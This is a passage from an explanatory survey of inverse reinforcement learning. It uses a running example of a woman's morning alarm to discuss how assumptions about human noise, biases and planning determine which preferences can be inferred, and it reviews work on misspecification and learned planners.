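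People's errors show how strongly they prefer one option to another. Under softmax choice, the two mornings in ten when Ana runs show how close the decision is. If she ran only once a year, the gap in reward between her two options would be much larger. Errors are also informative when people judge which of two pieces of behaviour is better. Skalse and colleagues show that if people make softmax errors in these judgements, enough comparisons of short stretches of behaviour determine the reward for everything that can happen. If people answer without error, the comparisons reveal only the order of the options in some environments.

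This precision comes entirely from the assumed form of the errors. Under softmax choice, a difference of 1.39 produces one slip in five choices, and an observer inverts that rule to infer the difference from the rate of slips. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of decision noise would not reveal the size of a preference in this way.

Ng and Russell had no slips to work with, so they chose among the remaining reward functions by a rule of thumb. They preferred the rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can find efficiently. Rawat and Rust describe later work showing that this rule amounts to a prior belief that most things have a reward of zero. Ana's degenerate decompositions are still ruled out because the planner is fixed, but the data alone no longer determine the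 reward function.

### What economists have to assume

Since the 1980s, economists have inferred wants from sequences of choices using *dynamic discrete choice* models. These are "dynamic" because today's choice affects tomorrow's options, and "discrete" because people pick from a list. Rawat and Rust show that the standard model in economics and the softmax models of IRL lead to the same formula, although they explain a person's unpredictability differently.

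In the economists' model, Ana never makes a mistake. Each morning she knows things that the observer doesn't, such as how well she slept or whether a friend is waiting for her. These add a random amount to the reward of each option, and she picks the option with the highest total. If the random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, her choices will fit softmax exactly from the observer's point of view. Ana sleeps on eight mornings out of ten because sleep is worth 1.39 more *on average*, and she runs on the other two because running is worth more to her on those mornings.

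The two interpretations share the same softmax formula, β and gap, but they lead to opposite advice. Suppose a system keeps Ana in bed every morning. If her runs are slips, the system raises her average reward from 1.11 to 1.39. If she runs when she has a reason to, she already takes the better option each day and averages 1.61, the natural logarithm of 5, so the system lowers her average to 1.39.

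Economists also explicitly model how choices reflect patience and beliefs. Suppose that getting up costs Ana 5 points at once, and that running makes her healthier later on. Her morning choices imply that sleep is ahead by 1.39 points, so the prospect of better health must offset 3.61 of the 5 points. This is the product of three numbers: how much she cares about her health, how much a later benefit counts for her now, and how likely she thinks it is that running will help. If she is sure it will help and counts later benefits at 90 per cent of their value, her health is worth 4.0 points. If she is sure but counts later benefits at only half their value, it is worth 7.2. If she counts them at 90 per cent but thinks running has only an even chance of helping, it is worth 8.0. We can't tell from her morning choices whether she cares moderately about her health or cares a great deal but doubts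 that running will help much.

Ana's world has two situations with two actions each, so her policy consists of two numbers, how often she sets the alarm and how often she sleeps in. But the account behind it has nine unknowns: four rewards, a discount factor, and four beliefs about where the actions lead. Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, so the analyst can estimate the beliefs from what actually happens. They often assume a value for the discount factor too, although Rawat and Rust cite a proof that the analyst can infer it under certain restrictions on the rewards.

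When people's wants are as obvious as a tennis player's during a game, which is rare, researchers can take those wants as given and infer beliefs from behaviour instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis that assigned the server a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. The researchers then used the direction of each serve to infer what players believed about their chances, and they attributed poor choices to distorted beliefs.

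Even with the discount factor and the beliefs fixed, the two numbers in Ana's policy are not enough to determine her four rewards. Economists get a unique answer by assuming that they know the reward of one action in every situation, which they call the *anchor*. If leaving the alarm off and running are both worth 0, only the rewards in the table's ritual column fit. If running is worth 10 instead, only those in the morning column fit. A wrong anchor also gives a single set of rewards, which is wrong but fits the behaviour equally well.

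Sometimes there is a natural anchor. Rawat and Rust report a 2026 study of people who read serial fiction one chapter at a time and paid for some of the chapters. A reader who gives up on a story for good gets nothing more from it, so the study set the reward for quitting at 0 and measured all other rewards against that. An equivalent of quitting is harder to identify for Ana at six in the morning.

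Without anchors or other restrictions, one can always set the reward for an action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. For Ana this gives −0.22 for sleeping and −1.61 for running, and the gap is again 1.39. Every situation then has a value of exactly 0, so she has no reason to look ahead, and she wants each thing to just the degree that she does it. This brings back something close to the greedy decomposition, even though the planner is sensible and can look ahead.

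Economists accept these assumptions because they want to predict how people would behave under untried policies. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past data contain almost no evidence about the effects of a lower one. Rust and colleagues estimated what Danish drivers wanted under the existing tax and then simulated the alternatives. They calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon emissions.

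Such predictions are sometimes right. In one field experiment that the survey cites, a model fitted to the untreated group accurately predicted how the treatment changed the behaviour of the treated group. The survey also mentions proofs that some predictions about new policies hold for every reward function that fits the data, so the analyst doesn't always need to know which one is true. A successful prediction is therefore good evidence that the assumptions work for that kind of change, but weaker evidence that the estimated rewards are what people want.

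### Routes on Google Maps

The largest application of these methods that Rawat and Rust know of infers travellers' preferences. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Matt Barnes and colleagues treat each stretch of road as a situation and each turn as an action, which gives about 200 million situations worldwide. The model learns a penalty for each stretch from its expected travel time, distance, surface, speed limit and road type, so that the routes with the lowest total penalty resemble those that people took. Rawat and Rust report that the reward model has 360 million adjustable numbers and that the team trained it on 110 million trips.

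The survey gives the gain in route quality as 16 to 24 per cent, measured by how often the suggested route exactly matches the traveller's. The gain was 15.9 per cent for cars and 24.1 per cent for two-wheelers. In the worldwide test for cars, the learned rewards matched 49.6 per cent of trips, compared with 42.8 per cent for a hand-designed rule based on travel time and penalties.

Several features of route-finding make this easier than working out what Ana wants. The traveller types in the destination, so only their preferences about the route have to be learned, and the map shows where each turn leads. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* notes in a footnote that several reward functions can produce the same trips, and that methods in this field add constraints to single one out. Any of those functions would work equally well for suggesting routes.

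The choice of planner made little difference to accuracy either. In a smaller test on selected cities, the team combined its most flexible reward model with three planners that allow for noise in different ways. The three combinations matched between 49.9 and 50.3 per cent of car routes, so route accuracy hardly helps to decide which planner describes how people choose.

The score measures agreement with what travellers did, so it can't show whether they would have been happier on another road. The trips also come from people who were using the app's navigation, so some of their apparent preferences may be a habit of following its directions.

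### People who are still finding out

All these methods assume that the person already knows how to get what they want, apart from some noise. But someone who has just taken up running may not know yet whether they like it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed planner with a person who improves over time. The person experiences the reward of each action, but an observer sees only the actions. The paper's example is a film service whose user tries several genres before discovering that they like thrillers most.

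What the observer can recover depends on how the person learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first consider a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss per step approaches that of always taking the best action. They assume nothing else about how the person learns. An observer can then find out which action is best by simply predicting each time that the person wants the last action they took. The total loss from following these predictions exceeds the person's own by at most 1 point when there is a single repeated choice, and by at most 1 point per situation when there are several.

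The observer can't learn how much better the best action is than the others. Suppose someone goes back to sleep every morning instead of running. They have no regret if sleeping is worth 1 and running 0, and they also have none if both are worth a half. Their behaviour is identical in the two cases, so any estimate of the difference in value must be wrong in at least one of them, and watching for more mornings doesn't reduce that error. The same problem arises with people who never make mistakes, but here it arises even though the person started out knowing nothing.

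Their other learner chooses by softmax at every step, using current reward estimates that approach the true rewards over time. The observer can recover the sizes for this learner as well. The observer counts how often the person takes each action, then converts the proportions into rewards as if the person had been an ordinary softmax chooser all along. Early exploration distorts the count, but its influence fades. Suppose Ana sleeps in on half of her first hundred mornings while she finds out what running is like, and on eight in ten from then on. The estimated reward gap between sleeping in and running is 1.21 after a thousand mornings and 1.37 after ten thousand, close to the true 1.39.

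Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method goes to zero if the learner's own errors shrink fast enough. When there are several situations, the guarantee covers the values of actions, which include their later consequences, so the observer would still have to separate out the immediate rewards. The guarantee applies only after the person has tried every action, and it is weaker if some actions are very rare. They conjecture a similar guarantee for another measure of error, which compares the choice probabilities implied by the estimated rewards with those implied by the true ones.

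Both kinds of learner eventually do well by their own standards, and this assumption replaces the planner. It excludes the version of Ana who wants to run but has a comfort bonus of 3 points that never wears off. She loses 1.61 points on eight mornings out of ten, and these losses never stop, so she isn't a no-regret learner. An observer who assumed she was one would treat her long experience as evidence that she likes to sleep in. Abdel Sadek and colleagues recognise that a softmax learner doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning, because it ends up with perfect estimates of every reward. They leave more realistic learners to future work.

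## What goes wrong when the assumed model does not fit people?

A comfort bonus that never wears off is one way Ana could differ from the planner an observer assumes she is. Psychologists have found many other such differences in real people. One of the best known is *present bias*, the habit of giving extra weight to whatever happens now. Present bias alone can lead a careful observer to the wrong answer about what Ana wants.

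### Present bias at six in the morning

Suppose a run gives Ana 6 points of discomfort while she is out and 10 points of well-being later. Sleeping in is worth 0, and she counts anything in the future at half its value. In the evening, both the discomfort and the well-being are in the future, so the run is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2 to her, and she sets the alarm. At six, the discomfort is immediate and only the well-being is in the future, so the run is worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1, and she goes back to sleep. She does this every day because in the evening she never foresees what she will do at six.

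An observer's model class may leave out present bias. The planners in the previous section, for example, discount *exponentially*, which means each further step of delay multiplies a reward by the same factor γ. For such a planner the run is worth −6 + 10γ at six, and γ times that the evening before, so the two values always have the same sign. If γ is 0.9, the run is worth 3 at six and 2.7 in the evening, so Ana would set the alarm and run. If γ is 0.5, it is worth −1 at six and −0.5 in the evening, so she would have no reason to set the alarm. Changing the 6 and the 10 doesn't make the signs differ either.

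The observer therefore has to find another reason why she sets the alarm. Random error can't explain this, because a softmax planner that gained nothing from the alarm would set it on only about half of her evenings. The observer must conclude that she enjoys setting it or likes being awake at six, similar to the ritual and morning rewards described earlier. Either explanation can predict her routine, but both imply that she would rather sleep than run. A system that acted on either one would let her sleep, although a run would leave her 4 points better off overall.

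Those 4 points, though, depend on the judgement that the factor of one half is a flaw in how Ana pursues her wants and should be left out. Someone could equally hold that caring less about later is part of what she wants, in which case she is right to sleep at six and the alarm is the mistake. One argument for trusting the evening is that Ana then has nothing immediate at stake, and ranks the two options as she would without any bias. But in the evening she also doesn't have to leave a warm bed, and it is easy to make plans that somebody else, or a later self, has to carry out. Her behaviour is the same on both views, so an observer who adds present bias to the model class can describe Ana correctly but still has to decide whether the one half belongs to the planner or to the reward function.

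Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, raise the same question with the example of a gym membership. They use *hyperbolic* discounting, which gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt) and matches how people in experiments change their minds as a reward gets closer. Suppose k is 1, and the rewards are −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising one step later, and 30 for the benefit a step after that. The plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so the person joins, but at the gym exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home without doing it.

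Skalse and Abate say that "better" no longer has a single meaning once a person's ranking changes with time, so there are several ways to decide whether the best policy should exercise or go home. Only exponential discounting avoids such changes altogether. Skalse and Abate also prove that when people discount in other ways, their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about their rewards to identify the right optimal policy, even if the observer models the discounting correctly.

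### Each added bias leaves the wants less certain

Steiner used lottery tickets and seatbelts to illustrate the tension he described between clear values and realistic psychology. If we assume people are perfectly rational, we have to conclude that they buy lottery tickets and leave their seatbelts off because they want to, and an AI system built on this assumption would try to preserve both habits into the far future. It would also conclude that humanity's survival can't matter much to people, since they aren't doing all they could to ensure it. Allowing for laziness, bias and poor foresight avoids these conclusions. But the more of people's behaviour we treat as a lapse, the less we can learn from it about their wants.

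To see the trade-off in Ana's case, suppose the observer knows that she loses 6 points by running and wants to work out the later benefit. She sets the alarm in the evening, so the benefit must look larger than 6 points to her then. She sleeps in, so the discounted benefit must be smaller than 6 points at six in the morning. How far this narrows down the benefit depends on which biases the model class allows.

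| Biases allowed | Benefits that fit her routine | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | None, unless she likes the alarm for its own sake | No answer |
| Later rewards count for at least 0.9 of their value | 6 to 6.67 | 0 to 0.67 |
| Later rewards count for at least half their value | 6 to 12 | 0 to 6 |
| The same, and in the evening she may expect up to twice the true benefit | 3 to 12 | −3 to 6 |

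Each row describes a more believable person than the one above it. In the last row, the observer can no longer tell whether Ana would be better off running, even after counting both biases as mistakes.

A commenter asked Steiner why driving without a seatbelt is irrational. He replied that no act is irrational by itself. Leaving the belt off is a mistake only if we already assume the driver wants to live.

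### Two doughnuts and one vegetarian lunch

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) was an early attempt to build such biases into the model. It considers, for example, people who smoke every day but wish to quit. A model that allows only for random noise might miss what they want.

Their program considers many possible people, who differ in their tastes in restaurants, their beliefs about which ones are open, and the amount of random noise in their choices. Some also discount hyperbolically. Of these, *naive* people expect to stick to their plans, as Ana does every evening, while *sophisticated* people know that they won't. A sophisticated Ana wouldn't bother with an alarm alone, but she might agree to pay a friend 2 points' worth of money on the spot whenever she stays in bed. Sleeping would then score −2 at six and running −1,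 so she would run. The program starts by treating all values within a limited range of each quantity as equally likely, then updates these probabilities as it observes people's choices.

In one test, a simulated person walks through a small grid of streets to lunch on three occasions, and eats at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. Under a model without time inconsistency, the person prefers doughnuts and the café visit must be noise. Evans and colleagues' program gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because they took a longer route there that avoided passing a doughnut shop. Someone who preferred the café but knew they were easily tempted would walk that way.

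The result shows that the option someone chooses most often need not be the one they prefer, but 0.59 is not much better than even odds. Evans and colleagues also showed the three lunches to 50 people, and 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly divided. In another experiment people saw only one walk, which passed close to the café and ended at the farther of two doughnut shops. Both the program and the human judges favoured two explanations over temptation: the walker didn't know the nearer shop was open, or liked the farther one better. Evans and colleagues accept that using human judgement as the standard is a limitation, and call finding an alternative a priority.

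Leaving a bias out of the assumed model can make inferences about a person much worse. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, compared inference using the true model of a person with inference that assumed softmax choice. Wrongly assuming softmax choice gave much worse results, both in randomly generated decision problems and in a driving simulation. But in many cases an observer who assumed the right type of irrationality at the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed softmax choice. In the driving simulation, even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness was better than assuming none.

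### How large can the error be?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors about the planner are harmless. In their model, a person uses a planner to turn their true reward function into behaviour, but the observer assumes a different planner. The observer then looks for a reward function that would produce the same behaviour under the assumed planner. The assumption is *robust* to the error if every reward function the observer could find is equivalent to the true one. The weaker of their two standards of equivalence requires only that both reward functions make the same policies optimal, while the stricter one requires that they rank all policies in the same order.

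Assuming that people behave optimally is not robust to any error, even by the weaker standard. By that standard, assuming softmax choice gives the right answer for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. This includes many careless people, but not Ana if we count her comfort bonus or her present bias as a mistake, because then she usually does what is worse for her. By the stricter standard, softmax choice is robust only to a wrong value of β, the rationality parameter.

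None of the standard planners is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong assumption about where actions lead. This matters in practice because estimates of how people discount the future vary considerably. In 2022, Skalse and Abate thought a slight error of this kind would presumably do only slight harm, but they left the question for later.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, after removing differences that don't affect how they rank policies, such as potential shaping, and scaling both to the same size. At a distance of 0 the two functions rank all policies alike, and at 1 they rank them in opposite orders. However small the error in the discount factor or in the probabilities of where actions lead, no observer who uses a standard planner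 can guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one. If we picture the two scaled functions as arrows, a distance of 0.5 puts them 60 degrees apart.

The weather example, in which half of all mornings are wet and a run is worth 0 to Ana on average, shows how a tiny error can do this. Suppose the observer believes that only 49 mornings in 100 are wet, and settles on a value to Ana of −490 for a dry run and 510 for a wet one. These average 0 by the observer's odds, so they fit Ana's behaviour. By the true odds they average 10, which would make running far better than sleeping. With larger values, an even smaller error would have the same effect, and nothing in her behaviour limits the size of values that cancel. A wrong discount factor causes similar trouble, because the amounts in potential shaping cancel between one step and the next only if the observer has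 the right γ.

Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the behaviour. For softmax choice, and for any other planner whose behaviour changes continuously with the rewards, a tiny difference in behaviour can go with an error close to 1. If Ana sleeps in on 51 mornings out of 100, softmax choice with a β of 1 puts sleeping 0.04 ahead of running. If she sleeps in on 49, it puts running 0.04 ahead, so almost identical records lead to opposite conclusions about what she wants. The mistake matters little if she is nearly indifferent, but a person with a β of 0.01 who prefers one option by 4 points would leave the same record.

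These theorems describe the worst case, and a single awkward reward function is enough to break a guarantee that holds for nearly all the others. Few people would propose that a wet run is worth 1,000 points more to Ana than a dry one. Skalse and Abate suggest that an observer might avoid the problem by excluding such reward functions, but the observer would have to be sure that the true one was not among them. They advise using IRL cautiously, inspecting the rewards it produces, and combining it with other sources of data, rather than abandoning it.

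### A more favourable bound

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they also begin with a bad case. They assume the rewards depend on unknown numbers, θ, and that the observer picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable under the assumed planner. They measure the gap between that planner and the person by the *KL divergence*, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more.

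In the worst case, actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any record of behaviour, we can then construct a person who stays as close as we like to the assumed planner in every situation, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones, yet the squared error in the inferred θ is more than half of the largest possible. Suppose an action is a number between 0 and 1, and a higher θ makes higher numbers more rewarding. If the observer assumes softmax choice, an action of 0.9 suggests a high θ. But suppose that when θ is below 0.001, the person is actually a billion times more likely than softmax choice implies to pick a number in a tiny range around 0.9. The action is then strong evidence of a very low θ, although the range is so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly differs from softmax choice.

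Real people are unlikely to have a quirk at exactly the actions that somebody happened to record. Hong and colleagues therefore look for conditions that rule out such people, and prove that

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π\* ‖ π̃)].

The left side is the average squared error of the inferred numbers θ̃ compared with the true ones θ\*. The right side is the average divergence between the person's policy π\* and the assumed planner's policy π̃ in the situations the person gets into. A better model that halves the divergence also halves the bound on the squared error.

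The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that once a rising reward has made an action less attractive, raising the reward further can't make the action attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, and warn that relying on the bound in such a case could produce catastrophically bad inferences without anyone knowing.

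They tested the relationship in small grids, where simulated people underestimated the chance of a wrong turn or cared too little about the future. They also used the game Lunar Lander, where the unknown was the position of the landing pad, and trained a policy to imitate ten human players. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the team made the assumed planner behave more like the players, the error in the inferred position fell. They saw no sign that a small error in the model led to a large error in the inferred position.

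Skalse and Abate object that the squared distance between two reward functions can be tiny when the functions rank policies in opposite orders, and huge when they rank them identically. They also object to the assumption that only one reward function fits the data best. This assumption explains why they seem to contradict Hong and colleagues, who prove that the harm from a wrong discount factor is at most proportional to the size of the error. Hong and colleagues can prove this because they have already excluded amounts that cancel. That exclusion is reasonable when the only unknown is the position of a landing pad, but much harder to defend when the unknown is everything a person cares about.

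The proportional bound can also be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 for a person whose real one is 0.8, the bound guarantees only that the divergence is at most 20. A much smaller divergence can reverse the wants an observer infers. The Ana who prefers running by 1.61 but has a comfort bonus of 3 runs on one morning in five, whereas a softmax planner with her true rewards would run on five in six. The divergence between the two is 0.97.

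That example also shows why we can't measure the divergence by checking forecasts. The bound compares what Ana does with what the assumed planner would do *given her true wants*. If we fit softmax choice to her mornings, it predicts them perfectly, with a divergence of 0, because the wrong wants compensate for the wrong planner. The Lunar Lander experimenters could calculate the divergence from true wants because they knew where the landing pad was, but to do the same for Ana, someone would first have to know whether she wants to run.

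### Drivers who overlook the ice

The wrong models described so far fit Ana's behaviour, so their forecasts would not reveal the error. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) found a case where standard IRL fails to fit even the behaviour.

Their simulated drivers have limited attention. At the start of a trip, a driver picks a set of objects to keep in mind and then plans the best route as if nothing else were on the road. The driver picks the set by weighing how well the resulting plan would really turn out against the effort of tracking the objects, which counts as a loss of 1 point for each object. The driver may also be biased towards noticing or ignoring certain things. For instance, people who have driven mainly in southern California may tend to ignore ice.

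The road is a small grid. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip, hitting a traffic cone loses 10, and each move loses 1 or 2. Ice carries no penalty of its own, but a car driving over it has a 40 per cent chance of slipping sideways, possibly into something else.

For the comparison, Banerjee and colleagues picked one layout and simulated 100 trips by a driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice. They made the task easy for IRL by giving it the true rewards, so it only had to find extra rewards or penalties for driving on ice, including ice between two cones. The most flexible version could also adjust the discount factor, the strength of softmax choice, and the chance of a completely random move. They then simulated 100 new trips with the fitted model.

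The fitted driver was much noisier than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The original driver had crossed two patches of ice between the cones about equally often, but the fitted one crossed the first and largely avoided the second. The probabilities that the fitted models gave to the original trips confirmed the mismatch, even for the most flexible version. One likely reason is that a driver who overlooks ice plans as if the car can't slip there, whereas one who gets a bonus for ice still allows for slipping and avoids ice where slipping is dangerous.

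This result comes from one layout, which the team chose because IRL failed on it, and the extra rewards covered only ice. Softmax choice could have matched how often the driver made each move if every move in every square had its own reward. It would then have treated each oversight as something the driver wanted, as it does with Ana.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether their own method could recover the biases. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases about ice, cones and parked cars, and gave each driver five trips in each of 25 layouts. The method recovered the biases about ice and cones well over a wide range, but was less successful with parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers attend to parked cars whatever their bias, so the bias has little effect on what they do.

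A second test used a more realistic simulator and ten recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, while a trained driving policy controlled the test car and saw only one other vehicle. Three biases about the position and motion of other vehicles influenced which one it saw. The method reliably recovered all three biases for 215 simulated drivers, using 80 short trips per driver, about 12 minutes of driving.

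Both tests used data from the same kind of planner that the method assumes, so they show that these biases can be inferred from driving behaviour if people drive as that planner does. The simulated drivers also never changed what they were attending to during a trip, whereas a real driver would if a child ran into the road. The method started from known rewards and inferred only the biases. Banerjee and colleagues leave tests on human drivers, and the problem of inferring rewards and biases together, to future work.

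## Can the model class be learned instead of assumed?

Six years before attention-aware inverse planning, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to infer a person's rewards and biases together. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, they trained a neural network to learn how a person plans, so that nobody would have to list human biases in advance. Others have tried to copy the way people interpret one another. A program might also be able to learn the concept of wanting from examples that people have labelled. All these approaches still need assumptions, and in Ana's case those assumptions determine the answer.

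### A planner learned from data

Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who attributes the missed deadline to present bias might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A system built on that inference might delete the draft so the student could enjoy writing it again.

One way to avoid assuming the wrong planner is to use a neural network as the planner. The network takes a map of the surroundings and a reward function, and outputs a policy. Training adjusts both the network and the reward function until together they reproduce what the person did. By Theorem 1, this method can't identify the rewards without further assumptions.

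One of their assumptions is that a person plans the same way in similar surroundings. In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah said he couldn't define "the same" formally. A planner that does one thing in one place and something unrelated in another is technically still a single planner. In practice, the team used one network for all the surroundings and relied on networks' tendency to find simple solutions.

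This still doesn't separate a person who pursues their rewards perfectly from one who has the opposite rewards and always fails. Shah and colleagues tried two ways to tell them apart. In the first, the observer knows what the person wants in some tasks, learns the planner from those, and uses it to infer the rewards in the others. In the second, the observer assumes the person is close to optimal, so it first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusts it to fit the person's behaviour.

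They tested both on twelve simulated people moving around small grids, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. One planned optimally. Five had a bias: naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, planning only a few steps ahead, or too much or too little confidence that a move would succeed. The other six were the same planners with softmax noise added. Each method received 8,000 examples of behaviour, and the version with known rewards also received the rewards for 7,000 of them. The score is the reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a share of the highest possible reward.

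| Planner used to infer the rewards | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0 |
| Assumed to follow softmax choice | 79.7 |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4 |
| Learned, with neither aid | 2.6 |

The bottom row illustrates Theorem 1. The score is 2.6 for all twelve simulated people, which suggests that the network did all the fitting and the inferred rewards hardly depended on whose behaviour it was. Yet anyone choosing a version by its predictions would have picked this one, even though its rewards were useless. When the team moved the walls, it predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal walker's moves, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started from an optimal planner.

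The learned planners beat the assumed ones in this table, but all five rows use the same kind of network, which plans only approximately. Replacing it with an exact planner raised the score for the optimal walker from 86.9 per cent, the figure with known rewards, to 98.1. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. This holds for each of the six walkers without noise, where the exact planner beat both learned ones although it allowed for none of the walkers' biases. On some of the noisy walkers it scored under 9 per cent, which brought its average over all twelve down to 71.9.

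The scoring partly explains why ignoring a bias did so little harm. Shah told Filan that success depended mainly on finding the square with the highest reward, and a biased walker who eventually gets there reveals which square that is. Ana's bias differs because it keeps her from what she may want most.

Neither aid would settle Ana's case. If she prefers to sleep, an optimal planner with a little noise already explains her mornings, so a program that starts from such a planner would not need to add a comfort bonus. Knowing some of her rewards would not be enough either, though it looks more promising. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets are exactly twice as good as one. Suppose tickets worth 3 points to Ana get her out of bed on half of her mornings, with no run to follow. Her comfort bonus is 3 if lying in bed is worth nothing to her, but zero if lying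 in bed is worth 3 points. To learn the bonus from this experiment, we would need to know how much she wants to stay in bed, which is what her friends disagree about.

We could measure her bonus somewhere less controversial, such as on the sofa, and assume it is the same in bed. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption very strong, because people probably have different biases in different tasks.

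Neural networks have improved much since 2019, so the loss from approximate planning may well be smaller now. Better networks would not improve the result in the bottom row of the table, because the planner there already fitted the behaviour well. Later researchers have often taken what Shah and colleagues called a middle ground, as in attention-aware inverse planning, where researchers specify the kind of bias and estimate its strength from the data.

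*Human irrationality* suggests that learning the model class is worth the effort. Suppose there are two rewards beside a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which one it is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can learn more from the optimist than from the rational person. But *Human irrationality* also found that wrongly treating a biased person as merely noisy can be worse than making no inference at all.

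### Copying how people read one another

People guess each other's goals all day without solving any equations. Psychologists call this ability *theory of mind*, and a Bayesian theory of mind treats it as reasoning with probabilities. In Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, the observer starts with a model of how someone with a given goal would act, and works backwards from the actions to the goal:

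P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings).

The first factor on the right comes from a softmax planner. The second is the probability of each goal before the observer sees any actions.

In experiments by Baker and colleagues, people watched a dot move through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. Suppose goals A and B are equally likely at first, and a wall with a gap in it stands in the way. A dot heading for A would go round the wall on eight trips out of ten, but a dot heading for B would do so on only four, because the gap is a short cut to B. If the dot goes round, A becomes twice as likely as B. People shown a maze like this also rated A nearly twice as likely.

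In the first experiment, the average ratings of 16 people had a correlation of 0.97 with a model in which the dot may change its goal on the way. But a rule of thumb, that the dot wants whatever it has just moved towards, reached 0.96. The rule did worse in the third experiment, where 23 people predicted the dot's next route. There, a model in which the dot could have a stop before its final goal reached 0.96, and the model with changing goals only 0.54. So the goal model that best matched people's judgements depended on the task, even in a maze, and the researchers had written all the candidates themselves.

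These correlations measure how well a program reproduces people's judgements about a dot that doesn't want anything. The participants had heard in advance that the dots were intelligent aliens, so nobody had to decide whether to treat them as having goals. Baker and colleagues list other assumptions in the model: the dot prefers short routes, its moves have the intended effect, and it tends towards better actions. The last is softmax choice, which by itself would imply that Ana wants to sleep.

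*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) replaces softmax choice with a planner that can fail. The planner searches ahead up to a randomly chosen limit, follows the most promising partial plan it has found, and plans again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens. The paper's inference method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After every move, it gives more weight to the guesses that fit the move, and it extends a plan only when the person has gone beyond its end.

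In one of their games, a player must unlock doors to reach one of three gems. The player uses a key on the nearest door and can no longer get the blue gem. The method still infers that the player wanted the blue gem, because a player who looked only a few steps ahead would make this mistake. The team also tried a taxi game, a game of spelling words with blocks, and recognising attacks on computer servers. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the moves.

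| Task | Possible goals | Inverse Plan Search (%) | Bayesian IRL (%) | Bayesian IRL that sees the whole path beforehand (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67 | 92 | 86 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74 | 33 | 80 |
| Block words | 5 | 91 | 56 | 96 |
| Server attacks | 20 | 87 | 5 | 100 |

Bayesian IRL did no better than guessing in the gem game and the server task, largely because it couldn't finish its calculations. When it was given the path, it could concentrate on the situations that mattered, and it beat Inverse Plan Search in all four tasks at this stage. So the advantage of Inverse Plan Search at this stage was mostly that it needed less computation. In the gem game it examined about 2,000 situations, compared with 250,000 for ordinary Bayesian IRL.

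The more realistic planner did help earlier on. After a quarter of the moves in the gem game, Inverse Plan Search was right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the IRL method that had been given the path beforehand. Its guesses also correlated better with those of eight people who watched ten of the games (0.89 compared with 0.51). When five people played, it found their goals in 79 per cent of the gem games and 73 per cent of the block games, although it had no information about how those people planned.

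The gem game has a known answer and a short list of goals, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that people's real goals are endless and that many are only steps towards other goals. A limited search budget explains someone who wastes a key better than it explains Ana, who knows at six what will happen if she switches off the alarm.

### Inferring wants from other wants

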